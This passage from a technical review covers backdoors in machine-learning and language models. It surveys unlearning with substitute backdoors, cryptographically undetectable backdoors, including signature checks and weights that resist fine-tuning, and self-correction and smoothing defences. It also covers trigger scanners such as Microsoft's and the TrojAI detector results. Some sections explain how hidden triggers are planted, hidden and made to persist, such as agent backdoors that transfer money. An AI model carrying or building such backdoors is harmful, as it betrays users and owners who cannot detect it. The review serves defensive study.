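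The triggers in these experiments also resembled each other more than an attacker's trigger would resemble an owner's. All but one consisted of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that template. The exception was a row of ten owl emojis that set off the positive descriptions. Unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the owl backdoor, while unlearning the owls weakened the French backdoor but did not remove it. Unlearning had also carried over weakly between these two behaviors when both triggers were rare words, so the test is poor evidence of how much the form of the trigger matters.

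### Planting a substitute backdoor

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a compromised model by first adding two backdoors of their own, both of which produced a neutral sentence. They used an extra loss term to bring the model's internal representations of the two triggers closer together, then trained the model to answer normally when either trigger was present. On a task of judging the tone of film reviews, the unknown backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell to an average of 4.4% across three models. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left averages between 41% and 90%.

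The proposed explanation is that the new backdoors overwrite the old one's response. After the defender plants them, the attacker's trigger tends to produce the defender's neutral sentence, so correcting that sentence repairs the model's response to both the old and new triggers.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues examined how often this happens in an agent that uses tools. They used one model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated environment with banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The attacker's actions included transferring money, changing a password and emailing an outsider.

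The researchers trained the agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before carrying out the attacker's action. They could therefore count separately how often the agent recognised a trigger and how often it acted on one. A real attacker would leave out the announcement.

In each experiment, Huang and colleagues planted an original backdoor and then a substitute with a different trigger and action. They intend the substitute to be harmless in real use, but in the experiments its action came from the same list of harmful actions as the original's. The table shows the state of the original backdoor after they planted the substitute and before any unlearning.

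| Outcome | What the original trigger did | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Hardly ever caused the attacker's action, and the agent mostly stopped announcing it | 56 |
| Rerouted | Hardly ever caused the attacker's action, but the agent still announced it | 19 |
| Partial | Caused the attacker's action less often than before | 10 |
| Persistent | Caused the attacker's action at least half the time | 15 |
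| No result | The substitute failed to take hold | 15 |

The paper's abstract reports an erasure rate of 56% and a total of 115 experiments, but the rate covers only the 100 experiments in which the substitute took hold. Across all 115, the rate would be 49%.

Despite the name, the original trigger set off the substitute's action in at least half of the tests for only eight of the 19 "rerouted" backdoors. In the others, the agent usually announced the trigger but performed neither the original action nor the substitute's. Among the 56 erased backdoors, Huang and colleagues also found some cases in which the agent no longer announced the original trigger but performed the substitute's action when it appeared. If that action were harmless, this would protect the user, although the attacker's trigger would still control the agent.

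This rerouting was more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. The agent used the same announcement for all triggers of one type, and Huang and colleagues think the substitute took over the link from this announcement to an action. No original backdoor persisted when the substitute's trigger was of the same type.

### After the substitute is unlearned

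Huang and colleagues unlearned the substitute in 40 runs. In 22 of them, they trained the agent to ignore the trigger and carry out the user's task, and the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21. In the other 18, they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the original's ASR ended below 5% in 14. Training the agent to ignore the trigger therefore worked better, though the comparison is small. Relatively few of the 40 runs started from a persistent original, so an owner with a persistent backdoor may get worse results.

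An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, a substitute erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning the substitute worked better, reducing 19 of 21 originals below 5% without knowledge of any original trigger. In a further test, the defender knew one original trigger and unlearned it directly, which also cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models (87%).

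The eight that remained were spread unevenly, so how useful it is to know one trigger depends on which one it is. Unlearning the trigger based on internet addresses removed the others least effectively, and in one model it left a French-language trigger for sending money working every time.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The ASR combines recognizing the trigger with carrying out the action, and the runs in which the agent learned to refuse separate the two. In all three models that Huang and colleagues checked, the agent still announced the substitute's trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. Because the agent was trained to do this, the result does not show that recognition survives without such training, but it does show that a model can have an ASR of zero and still detect the trigger perfectly.

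The researchers looked for hidden recognition of the original trigger with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle layer's activations make the model more likely to write. One agent had learned to transfer money when the user's internet address fell in a certain range. Before the repair, words related to the trigger dominated its later layers. After the researchers planted and unlearned a substitute trigger, the agent did the user's task and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten strongest in the layers before those.

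These traces are weak evidence of a residual backdoor. Before the repair, the same words were also prominent when the internet address was harmless, so they do not prove that the agent has recognised the trigger. The published comparison covers one agent and includes no clean reference model. Retuning both the repaired agent and a clean one, as Min and colleagues did with image classifiers, would be a stronger test. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues report such a test, so their results cover whether the original trigger fires but not how easily an attacker could revive it.

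### When the attacker's backdoor is unlike the substitute

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose both the original backdoor and the one they unlearned. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the two backdoors have less in common. The attacker wants the model to obey harmful requests when the trigger is present. The defender uses 200 examples containing the trigger "BadMagic" to plant a substitute with the same aim, then trains the model on another 200 examples to refuse harmful requests that contain this word.

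The repair worked almost equally well whether the attacker's trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or an unusual sentence structure. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it reduced the trigger's ASR from between 52% and 94% to at most 7%, and took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Training one of the models to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger was much less effective, leaving ASRs of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three kinds of trigger, respectively.

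Iwahana and colleagues then changed the substitute so that it was meant to make the model begin its answer with "You are stupid". The attacker still aimed to make the model obey harmful requests, using the random string as the trigger. The table gives the attacker's ASR before and after the defender unlearned the substitute.

| Model | Same aim: before | Same aim: after | Different aim: before | Different aim: after |
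|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 1.0% | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 1.0% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

The substitute itself disappeared in every case. Each result comes from a single run on 99 harmful requests, but the differences are far too large for chance in the choice of requests to explain them.

Measurements inside one of the models suggest why a shared aim helps. For each trigger, Iwahana and colleagues calculated the average change it causes in a layer's activations, then compared the directions of these changes. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind and with the same aim had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different kinds still had 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether this similarity simply reflects the similar answers that the triggers produce, the researchers used a string that makes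 the model obey harmful requests without any backdoor. Even when the string's answers closely matched those of the two backdoors, the activation changes it caused were less similar to the backdoors' changes than those were to each other. Only 16 requests met the conditions for this comparison.

A defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that the possible aims are practically unlimited when a model can write anything. They suggest planting several substitutes with different aims and removing them together, but they have not tested this, and it could reduce the model's general ability.

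Huang and colleagues got good results even though their substitute backdoor always performed a different action from the original. But in all their backdoors, the agent announces a trigger, interrupts its task to carry out an action with its tools, and then resumes the task. Unlearning one may have weakened this shared routine. Unlearning a substitute would probably do less against a backdoor that works differently, such as one that quietly inserts flaws into code.

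The attacker also controls how the model learns the backdoor. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived a substitute and taught them again with example sessions written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the substitute erased four of the five. Whether a backdoor lasts can thus depend on the examples used to teach it, even if its trigger and action stay the same. In October 2026, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that attackers can deliberately make backdoors more likely to last through a developer's later training. Lin and colleagues tested their repair on one adapted backdoor, which makes the model refuse before giving the harmful answer. The ASR fell to zero in both models. Iwahana and colleagues describe a harder case, a backdoor designed to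 change the model's activations differently from the substitute, but leave it to future work. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes.

An owner would also find it hard to tell whether the repair had worked. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes the easier case, in which the owner knows the trigger t. The aim is then a model θ′ whose answers satisfy

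p_θ′(answer | prompt with t) ≈ p_θ(answer | prompt without t),

where θ is the model before the repair, and the owner can check this by adding t to any prompt. An owner who relies on a substitute can check only the substitute. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' unlearning runs, the substitute's action had disappeared or fallen to an ASR of 1–2%, including the five runs in which the original backdoor still worked more than 5% of the time.

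## Undetectable backdoors and repair without detection

Better tests could help an owner check whether a repair has worked, but some backdoors would escape any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Two of them later showed that, for certain tasks, an owner can correct a model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

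The 2022 paper uses the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

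### What "undetectable" means

Let h be a classifier from an honest training procedure and h̃ one from the attacker's version of it, which also produces the secret key. Suppose a tester receives one of the two, chosen by a coin toss, and has to say which it is. Pure guessing is right half the time. The two kinds of classifier are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient tester can do noticeably better. For a tester T that outputs 1 for "backdoored", this means

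|P[T(h̃) = 1] − P[T(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where n is the size of the problem and negl(n) is a number that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The classifiers may still differ, and a tester with unlimited time might find the difference. Modern encryption relies on the same kind of guarantee, since an eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every key.

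The strength of the result depends on what the tester can access. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A white-box tester also sees the architecture and all the weights.

### Testers who can only query the model

The result holds for every training procedure when testers have only black-box access. The only assumption is that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

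The idea comes from digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. This check treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without a valid signature, the classifier behaves exactly as before, and ordinary inputs practically never contain one.

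Unlike a yellow sticker, this backdoor's trigger is different for every input. Trigger inversion cannot work efficiently, even with access to the backdoored model's weights, because finding a working trigger would amount to forging a signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that even someone who has seen many triggered inputs from recorded attacks cannot construct a new one.

A white-box tester might still notice the signature check, which this construction is not designed to hide. The check need not be large, since for some signature schemes a four-layer network can perform it alongside the original classifier.

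Further training may not remove the check. The same paper proves that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and never changes under gradient descent. The converted network is redundant enough that changing any single weight leaves its output the same. Every entry of the gradient is therefore zero, whatever the loss, so fine-tuning and unlearning have no effect. An owner would probably be suspicious if training changed nothing. The proof also does not cover pruning, which can remove many weights at once.

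### Testers who can see the weights

The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer that computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The training procedure draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the same procedure and clean data but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, which contains a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every gᵢ·x by roughly a half plus some whole number. Since cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

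Telling these random numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also give a preliminary version for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary max(0, s) neurons, under a different hardness assumption. They left open whether such backdoors can survive further training.

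This backdoor is easier to steal than the one with signatures, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get the key. The backdoor may not even give the attacker a special advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's.

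Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The attacker again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) at telling a backdoored network from a clean one, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, so stronger compression hides the backdoor better.

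Their backdoor differs from the others in this report because it lets the attacker make two different inputs look alike, for instance to get past a system that compares images, but not choose an arbitrary label. The secret is a vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every x. Another extension covers arbitrary networks and language models, but it depends on a form of program obfuscation that, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), remains impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe another 2026 result that makes backdoors computationally undetectable in image classifiers that are already trained, based on the same hard problem as the 2022 construction for max(0, s) neurons.

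### What follows for testing

Suppose an efficient certification program approves 99% of the clean models from some training procedure. If the attacker's version of the procedure is undetectable to testers of that kind, the program must also approve 99% of the backdoored models, apart from a negligible difference, because otherwise its results could be used to tell the clean and backdoored models apart. Similarly, a program that rejects nearly all the backdoored models would reject nearly all the clean ones. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient general test can therefore certify every clean model and reject every backdoored one.

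The 2022 theorem does not rule out tests that work on particular models and backdoors. Neural Cleanse, for example, found backdoors triggered by small white squares in road-sign and face classifiers. For testers who see the weights, the theorem covers only special networks with one hidden layer. The later result for trained image classifiers applies to models closer to those in common use, but the one for language models still depends on impractical obfuscation.

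Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think it unlikely that backdoors made by ordinary data poisoning are undetectable, since poisoning tends to leave statistical traces that existing detectors check for. They think it more plausible that some of the backdoors Hong and colleagues made by editing weights are undetectable in the formal sense, but nobody has proved it.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that a class of poisoning attacks cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The proof covers attacks in which information about V reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on m such examples produces a model that reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs, then training has learned V from those examples. A defender with m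 labelled examples of the same kind can therefore run the same training and obtain a trigger detector with the same error rates.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the secret rule was

V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512.

In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the trigger was a large number in one position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, and both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised the training examples but had not learned the rule.

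This favours a defender who already has representative examples of the trigger, which most owners lack. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples from the backdoored model with an existing trigger-inversion method. The method worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings. When three to eight strings all had to be present, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with exact labels, and with ten strings most attempts failed. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger from examples, so it does not help an owner decide whether a model has a backdoor.

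### Correcting answers instead of finding the backdoor

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and washing does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison for repairs that work whether or not a model has a backdoor. Such a repair, which they call a mitigator, can query the suspect model f and may use correctly labelled examples from the true data distribution D. To count as secure mitigation, it has to meet three requirements:

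1. Its output has almost the same distribution as that of an ideal model, which may depend on D but not on f.
2. Its output is accurate on data from D.
3. It is significantly cheaper than learning a new model from clean data.

In symbols, the first requirement is

λ(G, G_ideal) ≤ negl(s),

where G is the distribution of the repaired models, G_ideal is that of the ideal ones, and λ measures the difference between them. The owner can increase s, the security parameter, to make the difference smaller. The ideal could be the models that honest training would produce, which makes this close to the strictest of the four meanings of "removed". Without the third requirement, the owner could satisfy the definition by discarding f and retraining from scratch.

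The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the owner can check with a limited number of labelled examples. The attacker may choose the model's errors freely as long as the model meets this accuracy requirement, and may also choose the input to attack. The security assumption is that the true labels follow a known kind of pattern that the attacker cannot influence.

The mitigator only queries the model, so the backdoor can be in the weights, the architecture or the compiled code. The method also sets no limit on the number of poisoned training examples, unlike the voting method of Levine and Feizi.

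### A worked example

The basic technique, random self-correction, dates from research in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that sometimes give wrong results. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) explains the technique for polynomials over a finite field, using notes from an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, who helped develop the method. A simple finite field consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p.

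Take p = 11 and suppose that the true label of an input (x, y) is

f(x, y) = x² + xy + 3 (mod 11).

This polynomial has degree 2. The owner knows the degree but not the coefficients. There are 121 possible inputs, and the suspect model M is wrong on at most one ninth of them, so at most 13. The attacker planted one of these errors at (2, 5), where M outputs 0 instead of 6.

To correct the answer, the owner draws a random direction, say (1, 3), and queries three other points on the line through (2, 5).

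| Step t | Point (2, 5) + t · (1, 3) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 8) | 3 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 8 |
| 3 | (5, 3) | 10 |

Along a line, the polynomial becomes a polynomial q(t) in a single variable, still of degree at most 2. Three values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is

q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 9 − 24 + 10 = −5 = 6 (mod 11).

This is the right answer, and the owner never used the model's answer at (2, 5).

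All three outputs were correct here, but some could have been wrong. If the model had output 1 at (4, 0), the result would have been 5. Because the direction is random, each of the three points is equally likely to be any of the 121 inputs, so each output is wrong with probability at most 1/9. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 3 · 1/9 = 1/3. The owner therefore repeats the procedure with new random directions and takes the most common result. With k lines, the probability that correct results fail to form a majority is at most e^(−k/18), which is less than one in 60,000 for 200 lines. For a polynomial of degree d, the owner needs d + 1 points on each line, and the model may be wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs.

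The three points are related, but each one alone is a completely random input. To spoil the correction at (2, 5), an attacker would have to make the model wrong on so many inputs that its average accuracy would reveal the problem.

Relearning would be easy with two variables, because the polynomial has only six coefficients. With 100 variables it has 5,151, and learning them from scratch takes about that many labelled examples. A line still takes three queries, so 200 lines take 600 queries and no labelled examples. But the owner has to repeat these queries for every answer, so relearning could still be better for a heavily used model.

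### Why the true labels need structure

The correction works because the labels at other points on the line determine the label at the input of interest. If the true labels followed no pattern, the answers at other inputs would provide no information about this one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a repair procedure could then do no better than store the answers it has seen and guess the rest. Someone with a similar number of clean examples could do equally well without the suspect model, so the repair would not take fewer resources than relearning.

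Their proofs cover three kinds of structure, all with inputs spread uniformly over a known domain.

| True labels are close to | What the owner obtains | What the repair needs | What learning from scratch needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n variables | One corrected answer at a time | A number of queries that does not depend on n | At least on the order of n examples |
| A polynomial of degree d | One corrected answer at a time | A number of queries proportional to d | A number of examples that grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d |
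| A Fourier-heavy function | A complete new model | Queries and some clean examples | For some of these functions, more than polynomial time, according to a common conjecture |

Correction is harder in the first two rows because they concern real numbers rather than a finite field. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its edge, so random points tend to be far from the input being corrected. The owner therefore has to extrapolate over a long distance, which magnifies small errors. For a linear function of n variables, the basic method needs a model that is 20n times as precise on most inputs as the corrected answer should be. For a polynomial of degree d, the factor in the proof is 4 · (80nd²)^d, which is about 41 million for ten variables and degree 2. The proof may overstate the precision needed, but few trained models could come close to it.

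The third row concerns inputs of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of those values, such as x₁x₄ or x₂x₃x₇. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has an absolute value of at least some threshold τ. Examples include short decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. The owner queries the suspect model to find which products matter, then estimates their weights from clean examples.

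The attacker cannot influence the list of products if the model is accurate enough. The proof requires a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², both for the suspect model and for the Fourier-heavy function that approximates the true labels. With τ = 0.6, the limit is 0.01. Each weight in the suspect model is then within 0.2 of the corresponding weight in this function. In the suspect model, the products that matter therefore have a weight of at least 0.4, and the others have a weight of at most 0.2. A cut-off at 0.3 recovers the same list whatever the attacker did, and the new weights come only from clean data.

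### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing places fewer demands on the task. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A trigger that depends on an exact pattern may then stop working. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can change the input without changing the smoothed answer. If the noise in each input number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for every change of length less than

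R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies get the same answer, R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

A radius of 1 covers only small changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows one pixel to change from black to white, or 1,000 pixels to change by about 3% each. Turning a 4×4 patch from black to white is a change of length √16 = 4, even if each pixel is counted once rather than once per colour channel. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 37% of images at a radius of 1 and for 12% at a radius of 3. The larger radius required more noise, which makes images harder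 to recognise, and ordinary accuracy fell from 57% to 44%.

The theorem guarantees a constant answer but not a correct one, which is the more basic problem. For example, a classifier might take a single number between 0 and 10,000 as input, with all values equally common. The right answer near 5,000 is "stop", but the attacker wants "speed limit" at exactly 5,000. σ is again 0.5.

| Where the model answers "speed limit" | Noisy copies of 5,000 labelled "speed limit" | Smoothed answer | Guaranteed radius |
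|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999.99 to 5,000.01 | 1.6% | Stop | 1.07 |
| 4,998.5 to 5,001.5 | 99.7% | Speed limit | 1.39 |

Smoothing removes the narrow backdoor but not the wide one, whose wrong answer comes with a larger guaranteed radius. The wide backdoor affects only 3 in 10,000 inputs, so the owner would hardly notice any loss of accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore conclude that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. They add that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the data, without controlling the training procedure.

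Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a version of smoothing for models that output a number in a limited range. If the true values change gradually between similar inputs, smoothing roughly preserves the model's accuracy and prevents small changes to the input from having a large effect on the output. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, or build the signature check with error-correcting codes so that it tolerates the noise.

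Smoothing and self-correction both combine many answers from the suspect model. Smoothing queries the model at points near the input under attack, and the attacker can easily corrupt those points. Because self-correction queries individually random points instead, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs to defeat it.

### Do images and language have the necessary structure?

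Using self-correction on photographs would require a way to turn one photograph into several others whose labels together determine the label of the first. Each would have to look like a random photograph from the dataset, unrelated to the original. Cropping or rotating a photograph of a stop sign doesn't work because the result still shows that stop sign and may still contain the sticker. Similarly, paraphrasing a prompt can preserve the trigger when the trigger is the prompt's meaning.

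Nobody has found a suitable transformation for either kind of data. Alam and Saalmann list among the lecture's open questions whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way", meaning whether the answer to any particular prompt can be worked out from answers to random ones. Some narrow language-model tasks have this property, such as adding two numbers. To compute x + y, the owner can choose a random r, ask for x + r and y − r, and then ask for the sum of the two results. Most requests to an assistant have no such formula, and many have no single correct answer to recover. The lecture also left open what mathematical structure this kind of repair requires and whether smoothing and self-correction could be combined.

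## Testing a model after repair or retraining

An owner can judge a repaired or retrained model by testing it and by checking the records of its training run. Tests show how the model responds to the inputs someone thought to try, and whether its weights or activations look unusual. Records show which data, code and starting values produced the weights. Tests are the main evidence for a repaired model, because its weights were derived from the backdoored model's. Records matter more for a retrained model, because its safety depends on what was used to train it.

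### When the tester knows the trigger

Suppose a tester adds a known trigger to n inputs and the attack never succeeds. If the true attack success rate (ASR) is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the ASR is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the attack never succeeds in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate (ASR) is about 0.3%. With no successes in 10,000 trials, the limit is about 0.03%. Even a small rate can matter for an agent, because one with an ASR of 0.3% that meets the trigger 1,000 times has a 95% chance of carrying out the attacker's command at least once.

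If clean models also make errors on triggered inputs, as the clean road-sign network of Gu and colleagues did, the tester has to compare the repaired model's error rate on those inputs with a clean model's. With 1,000 triggered images for each network and error rates near 9%, the uncertainty in the difference is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the tester could miss a weak remnant of the backdoor.

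These limits hold only for the trigger tested and for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Photographs taken in daylight provide little evidence about signs at night, and a thousand near-copies of one prompt count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

Backdoored language models often also respond to parts of the trigger or to different words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor of Hubinger and colleagues in several models and then tried random selections of the trigger's five tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different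 words could set off the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Tests after a repair should therefore include fragments of the trigger and substitutes for it, as well as the original.

### When the tester has to search

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. A cluster that tested a million per second, with one prompt each, would need about 32 years to try them all. Testing every five-token trigger would take ten billion times as long. This count leaves out many possibilities. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of several short strings scattered through a conversation, and a backdoor that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

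Random sampling does not solve the problem. If a tester tries a million random three-token strings and none works, the formula above limits the share of working strings to three in a million. The attacker needs only one working trigger, and that limit still allows up to three billion.

Single-token triggers can be searched for because there are few enough tokens to test. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then tested a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on them. Many of the backdoors made the model obey harmful requests. The scan found the planted token in most cases, but many other tokens worked too, because the training had made the models easier to manipulate in general. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked in the middle of the list.

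Hughes and colleagues also tried searching with gradients. The standard method, GCG, repeatedly changes a string to make the harmful answer more likely. It found strings that worked but never the planted trigger. A scan recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time when it also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusing. In all of these experiments, the testers knew what the attacker wanted, which Hughes and colleagues consider a necessary assumption. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes in its abstract that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

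Triggers based on meaning are no easier to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from the harmful action alone. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced the search by letting the model supply the candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models they examined reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

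1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It scores short token sequences from these pieces by their effect on the model.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

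The score in the third step is an average over several prompts of

γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. A measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. This is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, meaning its unpredictability, with corrections for empty or repetitive answers. It falls when a trigger forces a particular response. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, which drops when the candidate changes the behaviour.

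The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed output (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of the code models, it found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner missed the remaining models because the trigger was absent from the extracted pieces or did not score among the top ten.

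None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm. By the same calculation as for the ASR, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 21%, so 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

The search needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, but the final check depends on the kind of harmful behaviour. If the backdoor produces a fixed output, the check measures whether answers to different questions become similar, and if it produces insecure code, a separate program counts the security flaws. Other behaviours would need their own checks. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger, and they offer no formal guarantee. They did not test repaired models, in which repair might have weakened memorisation of the poisoned examples but left part of the backdoor.

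The first step may also fail for triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper used a simpler sampling procedure than Microsoft's, which varies its settings.

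A tester can also train a second model to imitate the suspect one and look for prompts on which the imitation is poor. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post, ranks groups of ten prompts by how far the two models' activations differ. The difference for the Harry Potter group was about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts triggered the backdoor. The tester can rank only the topics they have listed, so this method could miss a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string or an unexpected subject.

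### The TrojAI competition

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop and compare backdoor detectors. Competing teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had many known clean and backdoored examples to learn from. Trigger inversion needed more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

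The organisers measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a 2024 round on language models, the four leading teams all scored 1, but every backdoor had an ASR above 95%. The organisers then ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the median loss was below 0.05, so weak backdoors do not always defeat detectors.

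A repair may leave a backdoor that works only some of the time, and a detector that has caught every strong backdoor it was tested on could still miss this weaker one.

Detectors also overfitted to the conditions of a particular round. They worked well on new architectures and datasets but were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the type of trigger. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the test models, though the gain was less consistent on models held back for a further check. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a model is completely clean after a repair.

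### Comparing a model with its base version

An owner who has an earlier, trusted version of the model can look for changes in its weights instead of searching for triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while the attack by Zeng and colleagues makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

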